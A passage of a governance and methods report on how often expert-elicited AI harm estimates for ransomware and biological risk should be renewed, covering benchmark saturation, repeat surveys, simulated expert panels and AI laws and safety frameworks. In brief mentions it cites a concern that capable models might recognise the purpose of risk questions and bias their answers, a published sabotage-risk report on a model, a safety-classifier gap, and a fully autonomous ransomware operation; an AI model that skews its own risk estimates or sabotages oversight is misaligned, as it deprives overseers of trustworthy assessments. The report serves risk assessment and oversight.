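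Those small averages include larger individual changes in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Those who stayed close may have anchored on their earlier forecast, or they may have seen no good reason to change their minds about 2040, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

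It does show that a small panel can't reliably detect small shifts. If the changes roughly follow a normal distribution, these shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. With nine experts, the standard error of the average change would be 0.3, larger than the experts' actual shift of 0.2. Detecting a shift of 0.2 at two standard errors would take about 80 people, even if all of them had answered before.

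A mixed panel is the best compromise. The organiser should invite all the original members back and replace those who don't return with people who have worked with current AI systems. Returning members should answer before they see their old figures. They can then compare the two and explain any difference, which also helps to catch mistakes.

### Keeping, extending or replacing the benchmark

Keeping the same benchmark makes the new table easiest to compare with the old one. This makes sense if the table expired because defences or prices changed and models still have plenty of room to improve on the benchmark. If models are close to reaching the top rows, the organiser can add harder tasks and keep some of the old ones for comparison.

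An extension is also a chance to drop misleading tasks. One of the five puzzles in SaferAI's pilot, Unbreakable, had taken the fastest human team 123 minutes, but the experts thought it was technically easier than that time suggested. A row based on it therefore implies less ability than its place in the table suggests.

A saturated or faulty benchmark needs to be replaced. Murray and colleagues look for a replacement that top models are far from mastering, that researchers accept as a good measure and that resembles the steps of the attack. For convenience, they also want tasks that can be ranked by difficulty, and scoring that doesn't depend on another AI model, because a change to that model would make old results incomparable. Jackson and colleagues report that participants at their workshop broadly agreed that tests should fit particular attack scenarios, and welcomed the move towards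 more realistic tests such as AISI's cyber ranges. Such tests may be harder to divide into rows than a list of puzzles.

Changing the benchmark can change the estimates even if no expert has changed their mind. In the ransomware study, estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because BountyBench was more relevant or just because its five tasks covered a wider range of difficulty.

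To measure this effect, the organiser can randomly split the experts into two halves and ask both to estimate the probability of a step for the same real model, one half using its score on the old benchmark and the other its score on the new one. If the halves give 55% and 65%, the difference of 0.42 in log-odds comes from the benchmark (or from chance, if the groups are small), not from anything that has happened since the last elicitation.

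### Separating a change of opinion from a change of panel

When only some of the old experts return, the change in the average has three parts:

new average − old average = (returning experts' new average − their old average) + (new average − returning experts' new average) + (returning experts' old average − old average)

The change in a panel's average combines changed opinion among the returning experts with the effects of experts joining and leaving. Suppose that the old panel averaged 45% and the new one averages 47%, a rise of only 2 points. If the returning experts went from 42% to 50%, their opinion rose by 8 points. The departure of experts who had given high answers lowered the average by 3 points, and the newcomers lowered it by another 3.

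This works exactly for averages but not for medians, so an organiser who publishes medians should also give the returning experts' old and new medians. A table showing how each returning expert's estimate changed is more informative still. With only nine returning experts, nearly all of them have to move in the same direction to be good evidence of a shift. If opinion hadn't shifted, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 7 to 2 about 18%.

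Whichever panel is used, the organiser should compare whole distributions, not just central estimates. At Yucca Mountain, the central estimate hardly changed, and the more important change was the increase in the experts' uncertainty.

### Asking 65 people again after a laboratory trial

The best example of a repeated elicitation about AI harm comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to work with language models and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

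For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had no protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%).

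Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them:

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

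The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the other two groups'. The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were too small for the differences to be statistically significant.

The trial clearly refuted the forecast that 27% would succeed with AI, since that would have been about 21 people and only four succeeded. The trial was weaker evidence about AI's relative effect. The two median forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. There were signs of a modest benefit. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

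Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. The survey asked for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 forecasters lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it the same and nine raising it. If opinion hadn't shifted overall, a split between lowering and raising at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The estimate from the trial's 15 most accurate forecasters fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

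A modest change was reasonable because the trial tested beginners using mid-2025 models, and its results left a moderate benefit from AI quite possible. A trial of beginners also doesn't measure the threat from experts who use AI.

The resurvey shows why matching matters. Parry and colleagues give the full group's first median as 0.3% in their text, but a footnote implies 0.2% for one of their charts. If the lower figure is right, comparing all 77 original answers with the 65 later ones would show no change in the median.

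It also leaves the cause of the change a little uncertain. Three months of other news had passed, and participants saw each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results. Their answers about the risk under different future trial results became much less spread out, which could be due to either the forecasts or the results they saw. A harm table's organiser could separate these effects by asking for a new estimate before presenting the new evidence, another after presenting it and a third after showing the other experts' answers.

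### Answers given in advance

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what they would think if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median answers for the risk of an outbreak in 2028 were:

| Supposed success rate with AI | Risk of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

For the first two rows, forecasters assumed that 5% would succeed with the internet alone. If a repeat now found that 25% succeeded with AI, an organiser could take a first estimate of the risk from the existing forecasts without reassembling the panel. For a result in between, such as 15%, linear interpolation gives an estimate of 0.5%. That is below a threshold for action of 0.6%, so an organiser using that threshold could leave the full elicitation for its scheduled date.

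The 2025 biosecurity study showed that this can work. When its researchers found that o3 could match a top team of virologists, they already had the experts' estimate for that case.

Prepared answers are most useful for events that would be urgent and are easy to describe. For a ransomware table, the organiser might ask how the total would change if a trial found that AI doubled criminals' chance of getting in, if a model in the fourth row became free to download, or if most firms began installing updates within a day. If the organiser asks only for the total in the row in use, each event adds one set of figures.

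But forecasters may not react as they said they would, especially if the event involves surprises the question left out. For example, a trial that finds 50% success might use participants with more training. The organiser should then treat the prepared answer as provisional. Small differences between answers aren't reliable either. Forecasters put the risk at 0.3% if a repeat of the trial found 5% success with AI, but at 0.2% after learning that the first trial had found almost exactly 5%.

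Prepared answers also go out of date with the rest of the table, and nobody may have estimated the combined effect of two events happening at once. When one of the events happens, a few experts should give fresh estimates without seeing their earlier ones. If the fresh estimates match the prepared answers for that event, the prepared answers for the other events deserve more trust.

Developers released four new frontier models while this trial was running. METR published a proposal to run such trials about twice a year, with developers relying on benchmarks in between. This trial cost $1.9 million, 190 times as much as SaferAI's ransomware elicitation, so it makes sense to spend a little more beforehand asking experts what each result would mean.

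### Language models as stand-ins for experts

A language model can answer the whole questionnaire again much faster than a human panel can. Lorenz and Fritz tested this with panels of five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, all played by the same model. Each expert gave an estimate with reasons, another instance of the model summarised the answers anonymously, and the experts then revised their estimates.

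Language models' estimates are good enough to take seriously. When the researchers hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to estimate it, the models were off by about 4.5 to 6 points on average. In a rerun of SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one human group's on average, much closer than the two human groups' estimates were to each other. For the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average.

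Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, adding observations made after the human experts had answered. GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. The simulated panel had no earlier answers to influence its new ones. In another rerun, the models' written reasons showed that SaferAI's question about ransom payments was ambiguous, because the models had included victims who pay nothing in the average. Once the researchers clarified the question, most of the disagreement with the human experts disappeared.

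The case against relying on simulated expert panels is strongest for the estimates that matter most in a harm table. Disagreements with human experts were largest in the speculative rows. For quantities such as the number of attackers, estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts were up to 70% lower than those from human experts. But when the hypothetical AI was very capable, Opus 4.1's predicted increases were larger than the humans', so no standard correction would work for every model.

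The simulated experts also agree with each other too much. Different characters played by the same model differed by only 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after discussion, while the same character played by different models still differed by 4.4. An organiser who uses simulated experts should therefore run several models and measure the spread of estimates in the first round.

Forecasting contests are limited evidence that AI models could replace experts when an elicitation is repeated. Bridgewater's AIA Labs reported in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) that its system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that AI models had reached parity there. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The objection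 is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Dominus (2026) found that none of the forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, reliably beat the market prices they had been given, so parity on those questions may be weak evidence of independent judgement. The test also covers events whose outcomes people can check, unlike most of the events in a harm table.

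Jackson and colleagues see a different problem in having AI models estimate the danger of AI models. More capable models might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias their answers. Policymakers may also trust human experts more, even where the models are as accurate. Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues don't want to exclude simulated ones, but they call for human oversight and more testing.

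For now, a simulated panel is best used to estimate how much new evidence changes a probability, while human experts supply the probability itself. The organiser can run the same model twice, once with the evidence the human experts had and once with the new evidence, and apply the difference in log-odds to the human estimate. Any bias that affects both runs equally cancels out. If the simulated panel goes from 40% to 50%, the shift is 0.41 in log-odds, which would move a human estimate of 55% to about 65%. The model's training data must end before the new evidence appeared, or the first run will already reflect it. The organiser should label the result as provisional and use it to decide whether to call the human experts back early, but not to postpone the table's expiry date.

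## Fitting the table to AI laws and company safety frameworks

Large AI developers already renew their risk assessments on a schedule, partly because laws require it and partly because they have promised to. A harm table used in such an assessment could conveniently follow the same schedule, although none of the laws and company frameworks discussed here sets an expiry date for probabilities elicited from experts. The deadlines apply to documents, so a company can publish a new one on time even if the probabilities in it are years old.

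### What companies have to renew

The EU's rules are the most detailed. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets them out. Companies can sign the chapter voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory keeps a framework describing how it manages severe risks in general, and a model report for each powerful model explaining why that model's risks are acceptable.

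California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers must publish a safety framework and keep it up to date if they train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must also report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in 2025 called for a yearly review of each large developer's safety protocol. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version, signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law and lets a new state office make further rules.

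In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports on its models. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the table below uses the versions of their safety frameworks that were current in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

| Text | What the company renews | Longest interval | What forces an earlier renewal |
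|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Assessment of its framework | 12 months | Reason to think the framework inadequate or not followed |
| EU code | Report on each of its most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions | A change in the model or its use, a serious incident, or signs that the assessment is wrong |
| SB 53 | Framework | 12 months | No event specified |
| SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use of its models | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule it chooses | No event specified |
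| SB 53 | Published report on a model | None | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
| RAISE Act | Safety protocol | Yearly in the 2025 bill | State office may add rules |
| Anthropic | Risk Report | 6 months | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one, needs its own analysis |
| OpenAI | Capability tests | None | A new frontier model, or a big change in capability or access |
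| Google DeepMind | Framework | 12 months | Reason to think it inadequate or not followed |
| Google DeepMind | Risk assessment of a model | None | New capabilities or materially better performance |

These intervals are no longer than the one-year maximum in EU banking law, and much shorter than the four or five years in US nuclear rules.

Outsiders' powers to check the documents vary more. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the rules, receives each updated model report within five business days, redacted only where national security law requires it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could demand information, get access to models or order recalls.

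California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives failure to update the framework as an example. The example does not cover an out-of-date harm table inside an updated framework. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to hold developers to account. In New York, the maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

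Anthropic must get an outside review only if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, internal committees make the main decisions.

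In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law go further and require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. Without waiting for the next report, such an evaluator could ask when a table's experts gave their answers.

### How old probabilities end up in a new report

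The EU code lets companies reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Suppose a company publishes a model report using a table of expert answers that are six months old, then updates the report every six months for two years without changing the table. By the last update, the answers are 30 months old, although no version of the report was in use for more than six months.

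Exceptions to the six-month rule can let a table go longer without an update. A company can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that has been through a full assessment. But a table can go out of date even if the model stays the same. The company still has to update the report if it has reason to believe the assessment is materially inaccurate, but it may not notice the inaccuracy unless it reviews the table.

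Companies don't have to use probabilities. The code accepts a rating such as "moderate" as an estimate of risk, and it treats expert panels as only one possible source of information. A company whose table has expired could therefore replace the number with a word, which nobody could compare with the old figure. It would be more useful to keep the old range in the report and mark it as expired.

Anthropic's second report shows that a regular schedule can reveal an error, but late. The report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and described the company's models as of 15 July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". One change followed the discovery of a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The gap had lasted eleven months, almost twice the longest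 interval allowed between reports. Any harm table that assumed the filters were working would have been wrong for those eleven months.

Outside review adds further delay. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the trust had not asked for a review of the August report, but METR reviewed part of it with access to a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the report described. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It had been more critical of the previous report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

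A verdict like that is a good reason to review any figure based on the same evidence, but it may come after the models have changed. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two months before METR's November review came out.

### Matching the table's dates to the report's

A table used in a report has to stay valid until the next report is due. If the table's maximum age is M and the next report is due after a time L, the table should be no older than M − L when the report is published.

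The maximum ages suggested earlier were twelve months for observed rows with good triggers and about seven months without them. A speculative row that forecasters expect models to reach in eleven months would get five and a half. The oldest that each could be at publication is:

| Maximum age | Reports every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | New that day |
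| 7 months | 4 months | 1 month | Not possible |
| 5½ months | 2½ months | Not possible | Not possible |

Suppose the experts give their final answers on 1 February, the table has a maximum age of twelve months, and the company publishes reports on 1 June and 1 December. In June the table is four months old and will last until the next report. In December it is ten months old and will expire on 1 February, four months before the next report. The company should therefore review the table in September. If it fails, the company has to start a new eight-week elicitation by 6 October to finish in time for the December report.

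If no table could stay valid until the next report, the company can publish the figure with its own expiry date and state what it will do when that date arrives. For example, it might promise to apply the safeguards planned for the next row unless a review has confirmed the figure.

#### Making the dates binding

A company can use the EU code to turn a table's expiry date into a duty. In each model report, the company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If one occurs, that is grounds for updating the report. The list could therefore include the table passing its maximum age without a review, or a review moving a figure across the threshold for adding a safeguard. It shouldn't include every trigger, because updating the report requires a full risk assessment and most triggers call only for a review of the table.

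Companies have a reason to keep this list short, since each item could create work for them. But the AI Office sees the list and could ask why the table's age isn't on it.

SB 53 offers another route because it requires a large developer to write and publish a framework and then comply with it, as Mayer Brown explains. If the company puts the table's maximum age in its framework, ignoring that limit would violate the law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on both the EU code and SB 53, has a section on updating model reports where such a clause would fit.

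The EU code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. Better software alone can raise a model's log-odds by 0.6, which would take it from 55% to 69%, so a cautious company could use the 69% row from the start.

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and may use forecasts and surveys to do so. The same forecasts can help set the expiry dates of speculative rows. If a signatory later expects such a model sooner, it should bring those dates forward.

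Whichever rules apply, the report should list each probability with the date the experts gave it. The EU code already requires a version number, a date and a log of changes for each update, but these don't show how old an unchanged figure is. Regulators could make the experts' date compulsory when they next revise the rules. According to the National Law Review, a California state department must recommend changes to the law every year from 2027. The EU code's chairs proposed reviewing the code about every two years in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute.

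### Retesting after a set increase in compute

The companies' first frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI chose a twofold increase that December, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold in May 2024.

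Under such a rule, tests become more frequent as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, an increase by a factor of m takes ln m ÷ ln g years. An example in Anthropic's current policy has computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripling in a year, so g = 9. Twice that rate of progress would mean two years' growth in one, or g = 81:

| Retest after an increase of | At 9× a year | At 81× a year |
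|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4× | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6× | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Anthropic also wanted a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests should give a warning when a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. If effective compute then increased fourfold before the next test, it would still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but extended the time limit from three months to six, because the shorter limit had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) also records that one round of tests finished three days late, and that the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company concluded that nobody could yet predict confidently how large a buffer should be.

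Anthropic's current policy, rewritten in February 2026, has no compute multiple. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite welcomed the end of some older requirements, saying they had distorted the company's safety work. Anthropic now publishes an extra analysis when it judges a model to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. This avoids pointless tests but leaves the judgement to the company. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks set no multiple either. The EU code still lets a company use training compute to decide when to run lighter tests, but the company chooses the amount.

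Training compute would be a poor basis for a harm table's expiry date. Better tools can raise a model's score without new training, and a larger training run doesn't affect whether last year's ransom figures are still right. But a developer knows the size of a run before it has a model to test. A developer planning a fourfold increase could contact experts when training starts, then use the benchmark score to decide whether to go ahead with a new elicitation.

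### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic moved towards this approach in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required an argument that each model was far enough from the company's danger thresholds. By February 2026, it was finding it hard to confidently rule out that models had crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but the assessment was more subjective than it wanted, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

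In other industries, companies usually write a safety case before a product goes into use and seldom revise it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated system for keeping safety cases current, using methods from self-driving cars. Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in the safety case, so that a change in an indicator shows which claims need review. The paper demonstrates the system on a safety case template for AI's hacking abilities.

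A harm table could be one piece of evidence in such a case. Suppose a company claims that expected ransomware damage with its model available is below $150 million a year, citing a row that gives $110 million. The indicators could be the model's latest score, the total from the most recent run of the whole risk model, and the age of the experts' answers. If a retest moves the model to a row that gives $160 million, the company knows immediately that its claim has failed. If only the experts' answers have passed their age limit, the claim is no longer supported but may still be true, and the company should start a review.

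Automatic updates work only for inputs that someone measures, such as the average ransom payment. A total that software recalculates every day may look current even if it depends on a probability that an expert estimated three years ago. The safety case should therefore show the age of its oldest expert estimate next to the date of the last calculation.

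## A worked case: a ransomware table from 2025

SaferAI published its table for ransomware attacks on small firms in December 2025, so we can now test expiry rules on a year of events. SaferAI called the figures illustrative and never adopted any of the rules below. The experts must have finished their estimates by October 2025, when SaferAI ran its last simulations, so we count the table's age from then.

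### A year of scores

The organiser has two scores to watch. Five of the table's ten quantities depend on Cybench: spreading through the network, encrypting the data, getting the victim to pay, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. The other five depend on BountyBench: getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights, the number of criminal groups and the attempts each group makes.

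The 2026 Cybench figures come from the web page *Section 3*, which summarises the cyber chapter of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier figures come from SaferAI's ransomware study and Epoch AI's account of the AI Digest survey.

| Date | Benchmark | Score | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Cybench | 12.5% | GPT-4o |
| Around the end of 2024 | Cybench | 35% | Starting figure in the survey |
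| February 2025 | BountyBench | 5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Autumn 2025 | Cybench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 37 of the 42 tasks |
| October 2025 | BountyBench | 12.5% | OpenAI's Codex CLI with o3, up to three attempts; the latest result SaferAI used |
| End of 2025 | Cybench | 82% | Closing figure in the survey |
| Late 2025 model, tested again later | Cybench | 89% | Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 tasks |
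| February 2026 | Cybench | 100% | Claude Opus 4.6, on 35 tasks |
| April 2026 | Cybench | 100% | Claude Mythos Preview, on 35 tasks; Anthropic now considers the test saturated |

These scores aren't strictly comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only about 20% on Cybench in February 2025, after the survey had recorded 35%, presumably because the testers used different software around the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) gives a result of about 100% within 30 attempts, while *Section 3* gives 100% as a single-attempt score. If AI World is right, the first perfect score that counts for the table came in April, not February.

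The BountyBench score was probably out of date when SaferAI used it. SaferAI acknowledges that the leaderboard had no results for newer models, so the table probably understated the risk from the best AI. Suppose, though, that 12.5% was still correct in October 2025. At Cybench's 2025 pace of 2.1 log-odds a year, the score would pass 80% in May 2027. At SWE-Bench Pro's pace of 3.9, it would have done so in August 2026. An organiser can't tell which pace is closer to BountyBench's without running the test, which SaferAI says it may do in future.

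### Two faults in matching scores to rows

Under SaferAI's method, even a perfect Cybench score from Anthropic could not put a model in the top row, which is for the 38th of 42 puzzles. Anthropic ran only 35 of the tasks because of limits in its test infrastructure. If the seven missing tasks count as failures, a model that solves all 35 scores 35 out of 42, which rounds down to the row for the 34th puzzle.

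This fault was hard to notice in 2025 because all three methods SaferAI tried for converting Claude Sonnet 4.5's result led to the same row of the human experts' table. Two of the methods used the model's separate scores on easy, medium and hard tasks (about 99%, 50% and 14%). The methods give different rows only near the top. A simple repair is to multiply 42 by the share of tested tasks that the model solved. This overstates the model's ability if the testers left out the hardest tasks, but overstating it is safer than understating it.

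The BountyBench conversion has a different problem. The best system solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. SaferAI added those ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It then rounded down to the row it describes as 13th, for a flaw in a program called LibreChat. But in its list of rows, the LibreChat task that the experts saw is 16th, and the 13th is a different flaw in the same program.

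If the list is right, SaferAI chose too high a row for current AI and should have taken the figures for five quantities from the row for the 3rd task. Counting solved tasks, as SaferAI did for Cybench, would also lead to that row. Neither fault comes from the table's age, so an expiry date wouldn't reveal them.

### A benchmark that was nearly used up at publication

A trigger at 80% of the ceiling leaves time for an eight-week elicitation and one large release. The Cybench score was 82% by the end of 2025, so the trigger would have gone off before publication or within weeks of it. Counting untested tasks as failures makes no difference, because it lowers the score and the ceiling by the same proportion.

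SaferAI had looked for unsaturated benchmarks, and when it checked, the best Cybench score was 55%. Even at 2.1 log-odds a year, a score of 55% would reach 80% in seven months, and the best score got there in about three.

The benchmark should still have room for scores to rise when the table is a year old, about 1.15 years after the elicitation starts (eight weeks of work and twelve months of use). At 2.1 log-odds a year, the score would rise by 2.4 over that period. To end at 80% (log-odds of 1.39), it would have to start at 26% (−1.04). Organisers should therefore choose a benchmark on which the best model solves no more than about a quarter of the tasks. At SWE-Bench Pro's pace the limit would be 4%, and experts may have little useful to say about a test that models almost always fail.

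Official estimates of the pace would also have misled a careful organiser. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could handle was doubling about every eight months. The Decoder reports that AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

Epoch AI considers the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but many of the benchmarks first used to compare them barely showed the difference because they were close to saturated. Both models would probably have had the same figures for all five Cybench quantities in the ransomware table.

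### Three policies compared

Suppose that each new elicitation takes eight weeks and costs $10,000, as the first did, and that a review takes four weeks and costs $2,500. The top row takes effect in February 2026, with the first perfect score.

If the only rule is a twelve-month maximum age, nobody has to look at the table until October 2026, or December if the organiser counts from publication. The one advantage of waiting is a better choice of replacement benchmarks. One candidate is ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 real software flaws. Anthropic found that every model could at least reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the sandbox of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

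With only the 80% trigger, the organiser starts a new elicitation in January 2026 and has a new table by early March. How long the new table lasts depends on its benchmark. Suppose the organiser chose CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. SaferAI had considered it for the first table. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51% on CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. That last score would have set off the trigger again in April, about a month after the new table came out. The limit of a quarter would have ruled out CyberGym from the start.

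The third policy combines the maximum age and the trigger, and begins with a review. The reviewers work through January, the new elicitation takes up February and March, and the maximum age doesn't come into play before December. In this table, the higher figures are for an organiser who chose CyberGym:

| Policy | First check of the table | Months of use after the top row came into force | Elicitations | Cost |
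|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month maximum age | October 2026 | 8 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Trigger at 80% | January 2026 | 1 or less | 1 or 2 | $10,000 or $20,000 |
| Both, with a review first | January 2026 | About 2 | 1 or 2 | $12,500 or $25,000 |

The trigger clearly beats the fixed date here. Even at $25,000, the combined policy costs only $15,000 more than the fixed date, and it avoids six months of relying on a row that can't distinguish between models. The extra spending is worthwhile if relying on that row would cost more than $2,500 a month, or about 0.03% of the monthly ransomware losses in SaferAI's baseline. But the trigger works only if somebody reads the system cards, because an organiser who relied on the outdated public leaderboard would have done nothing.

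The review is harder to justify in this case. It delays the new table by a month, and reviewers can't add the missing rows. It could show that only Cybench needs replacing, in which case experts would have to re-estimate five quantities instead of ten. If that smaller elicitation costs less than $7,500, the review pays for itself. Otherwise, it seems better to start recruiting experts immediately and decide which quantities to reopen during recruitment.

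### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

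According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, from the same month, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. AI may have played a part in many of the breaches.

Neither report would set off the incident trigger suggested earlier for common harms, which requires an unusual method or an unusually large loss. The UK centre said the methods weren't new, and the Japanese figure is a count of reports that doesn't include losses. That trigger is too narrow, because an eightfold rise is a good reason to review the table. It should also cover a doubling in an official count of attacks.

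A different event would have set off the narrower trigger months earlier. According to the *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) from Resilience, a cyber insurer, security researchers documented the first ransomware operation to run from start to finish with no human in control. Resilience calls this a warning shot but thinks such cases also distort people's view of the risk.

That case bears directly on one of the table's inputs, the number of attacks a ten-person group attempts in a year. SaferAI had three estimates: 150 based on how much work ten people can do, 350 based on past successes, and 400 assuming that a group needs one paid ransom a month. It chose 200, giving most weight to the first. If software can run the whole attack, the group's working hours no longer limit the number of attempts.

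The British report is relevant to the same input. In SaferAI's workshop, some experts expected AI to let groups attack much more often, while others doubted that groups would want the extra attention. The faster and more persistent attacks described in the report give some support to the first view. The report has less evidence about the number of groups. Some experts had argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware business was acceptance by an established gang, which AI doesn't help with. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

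The reports can't show whether the table's probabilities of success are right. The Japanese count isn't limited to ransomware or small firms, and one break-in at a shared supplier can produce many reports. The reports don't help much with choosing a row either. In October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so the best of them could probably solve nearly all of Cybench by then. A gang with a free model would therefore get the same Cybench row as a gang with stolen access to the strongest model.

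Even complete loss figures might not show which of SaferAI's two damage estimates fits better. Its simulated experts put the most likely yearly damage from this kind of attack at $103 million with the AI of late 2025, and at $196 million with AI that saturates both benchmarks. But the 90% range was $9 million to $1.7 billion for the first estimate and $30 million to $2.9 billion for the second, so almost any plausible total would fit both.

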